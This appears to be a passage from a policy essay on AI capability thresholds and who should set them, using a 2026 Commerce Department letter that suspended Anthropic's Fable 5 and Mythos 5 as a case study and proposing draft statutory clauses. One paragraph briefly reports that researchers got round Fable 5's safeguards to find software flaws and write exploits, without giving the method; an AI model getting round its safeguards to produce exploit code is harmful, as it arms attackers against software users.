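Officials can avoid thresholds altogether by deciding about one system at a time. The US government did this on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

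Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the concern, and that other public models could find the same flaws. The second point is a defence only if the threshold is relative to what other models can do. Under a fixed threshold, it would show only that several companies' models had exceeded the limit. Anthropic could not know which kind of threshold the government was using.

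The department exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

This was far faster than any rulemaking. If the flaw had been as serious as officials feared, a proposal with a comment period would have left it open for months. The pressure also led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and government testers agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

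Customers lost the service without warning, and other developers learned nothing about what would get their own models withdrawn. The final letter reserved the right to bring the controls back but set no criteria for doing so and provided for no hearing or appeal. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that such letters, unlike licences, do not need sign-off from other departments.

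The legal basis was also weak. One of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the department applied it to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the bureau had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* takes a similar view, on the grounds that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model itself. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June.

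Private letters have often been a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In 2022, a general rule on chips followed the letters to Nvidia and AMD within about six weeks. In August 2026, the government instead finished a "voluntary" framework and kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear even which models the framework covers. OpenAI had already held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

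Officials have a fair reason to keep their tests secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the threshold. Tech Policy Press suggests publishing the capabilities that trigger a review while keeping the benchmarks classified. The sample clause likewise makes its limit of 120 public and keeps its projects secret.

### Officials or legislators

The case for leaving the threshold to officials is that they can act faster than legislators and with newer information. Legislators in 2024 could not have known how far scaffolds or reasoning would raise a model's score, and a company that finds a gap in a statute can use it until legislators amend it. Statutes also stay vague when no regulator can fill in the details. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of Illinois, which requires AI companies to hire auditors who follow "best practices" but gives no agency express power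 to define them. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards.

However, expertise cannot tell an official whether AI should be allowed to do 40% or 60% of remote work. The answer determines who loses a job and who may go to prison, and voters can remove a legislator who gets it wrong. Officials also hear mostly from companies, which have the staff to write comments. The old limits on computer exports kept rising partly because of manufacturers' forecasts. A government can also use discretion to help its friends. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes a hypothetical in which one party gets early access to a new model before an election. It notes that the government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it sent the June letter, but says the action may have been legitimate.

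Most of the disagreement goes away if the law separates the value judgement from the measurement. Legislators can choose one half, and the regulator can work out what one half means on next year's projects. The regulator also needs some room to act in a hurry, but only in the direction that companies will not lobby for:

> The regulator must replace the official projects every year, keeping the 2025 mix of work, and adjust the limit so that the reference system scores as far below it as it did on the first set. The regulator may lower the limit by up to 24 projects for up to a year, after giving 30 days' notice. Only the legislature may raise it. The regulator may order a person to switch off a named system for up to 30 days. It must give written reasons with the order, and a court must hear any appeal within seven days.

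The cap of 24 projects keeps the limit at 40% or more of the work. Even at 96 projects, Fable 5.2 would stay lawful for existing customers, because it was on sale before the exemption's cutoff date. A mistaken reduction would expire within a year and would mostly delay new products.

Under the second paragraph, the Commerce Department could still have taken Fable 5 offline on the evening of 12 June. It would have had to tell Anthropic why, and the company could have shown a judge its evidence about other models by 19 June. The order would have lapsed on 12 July, and the government turned out to need less time than that.
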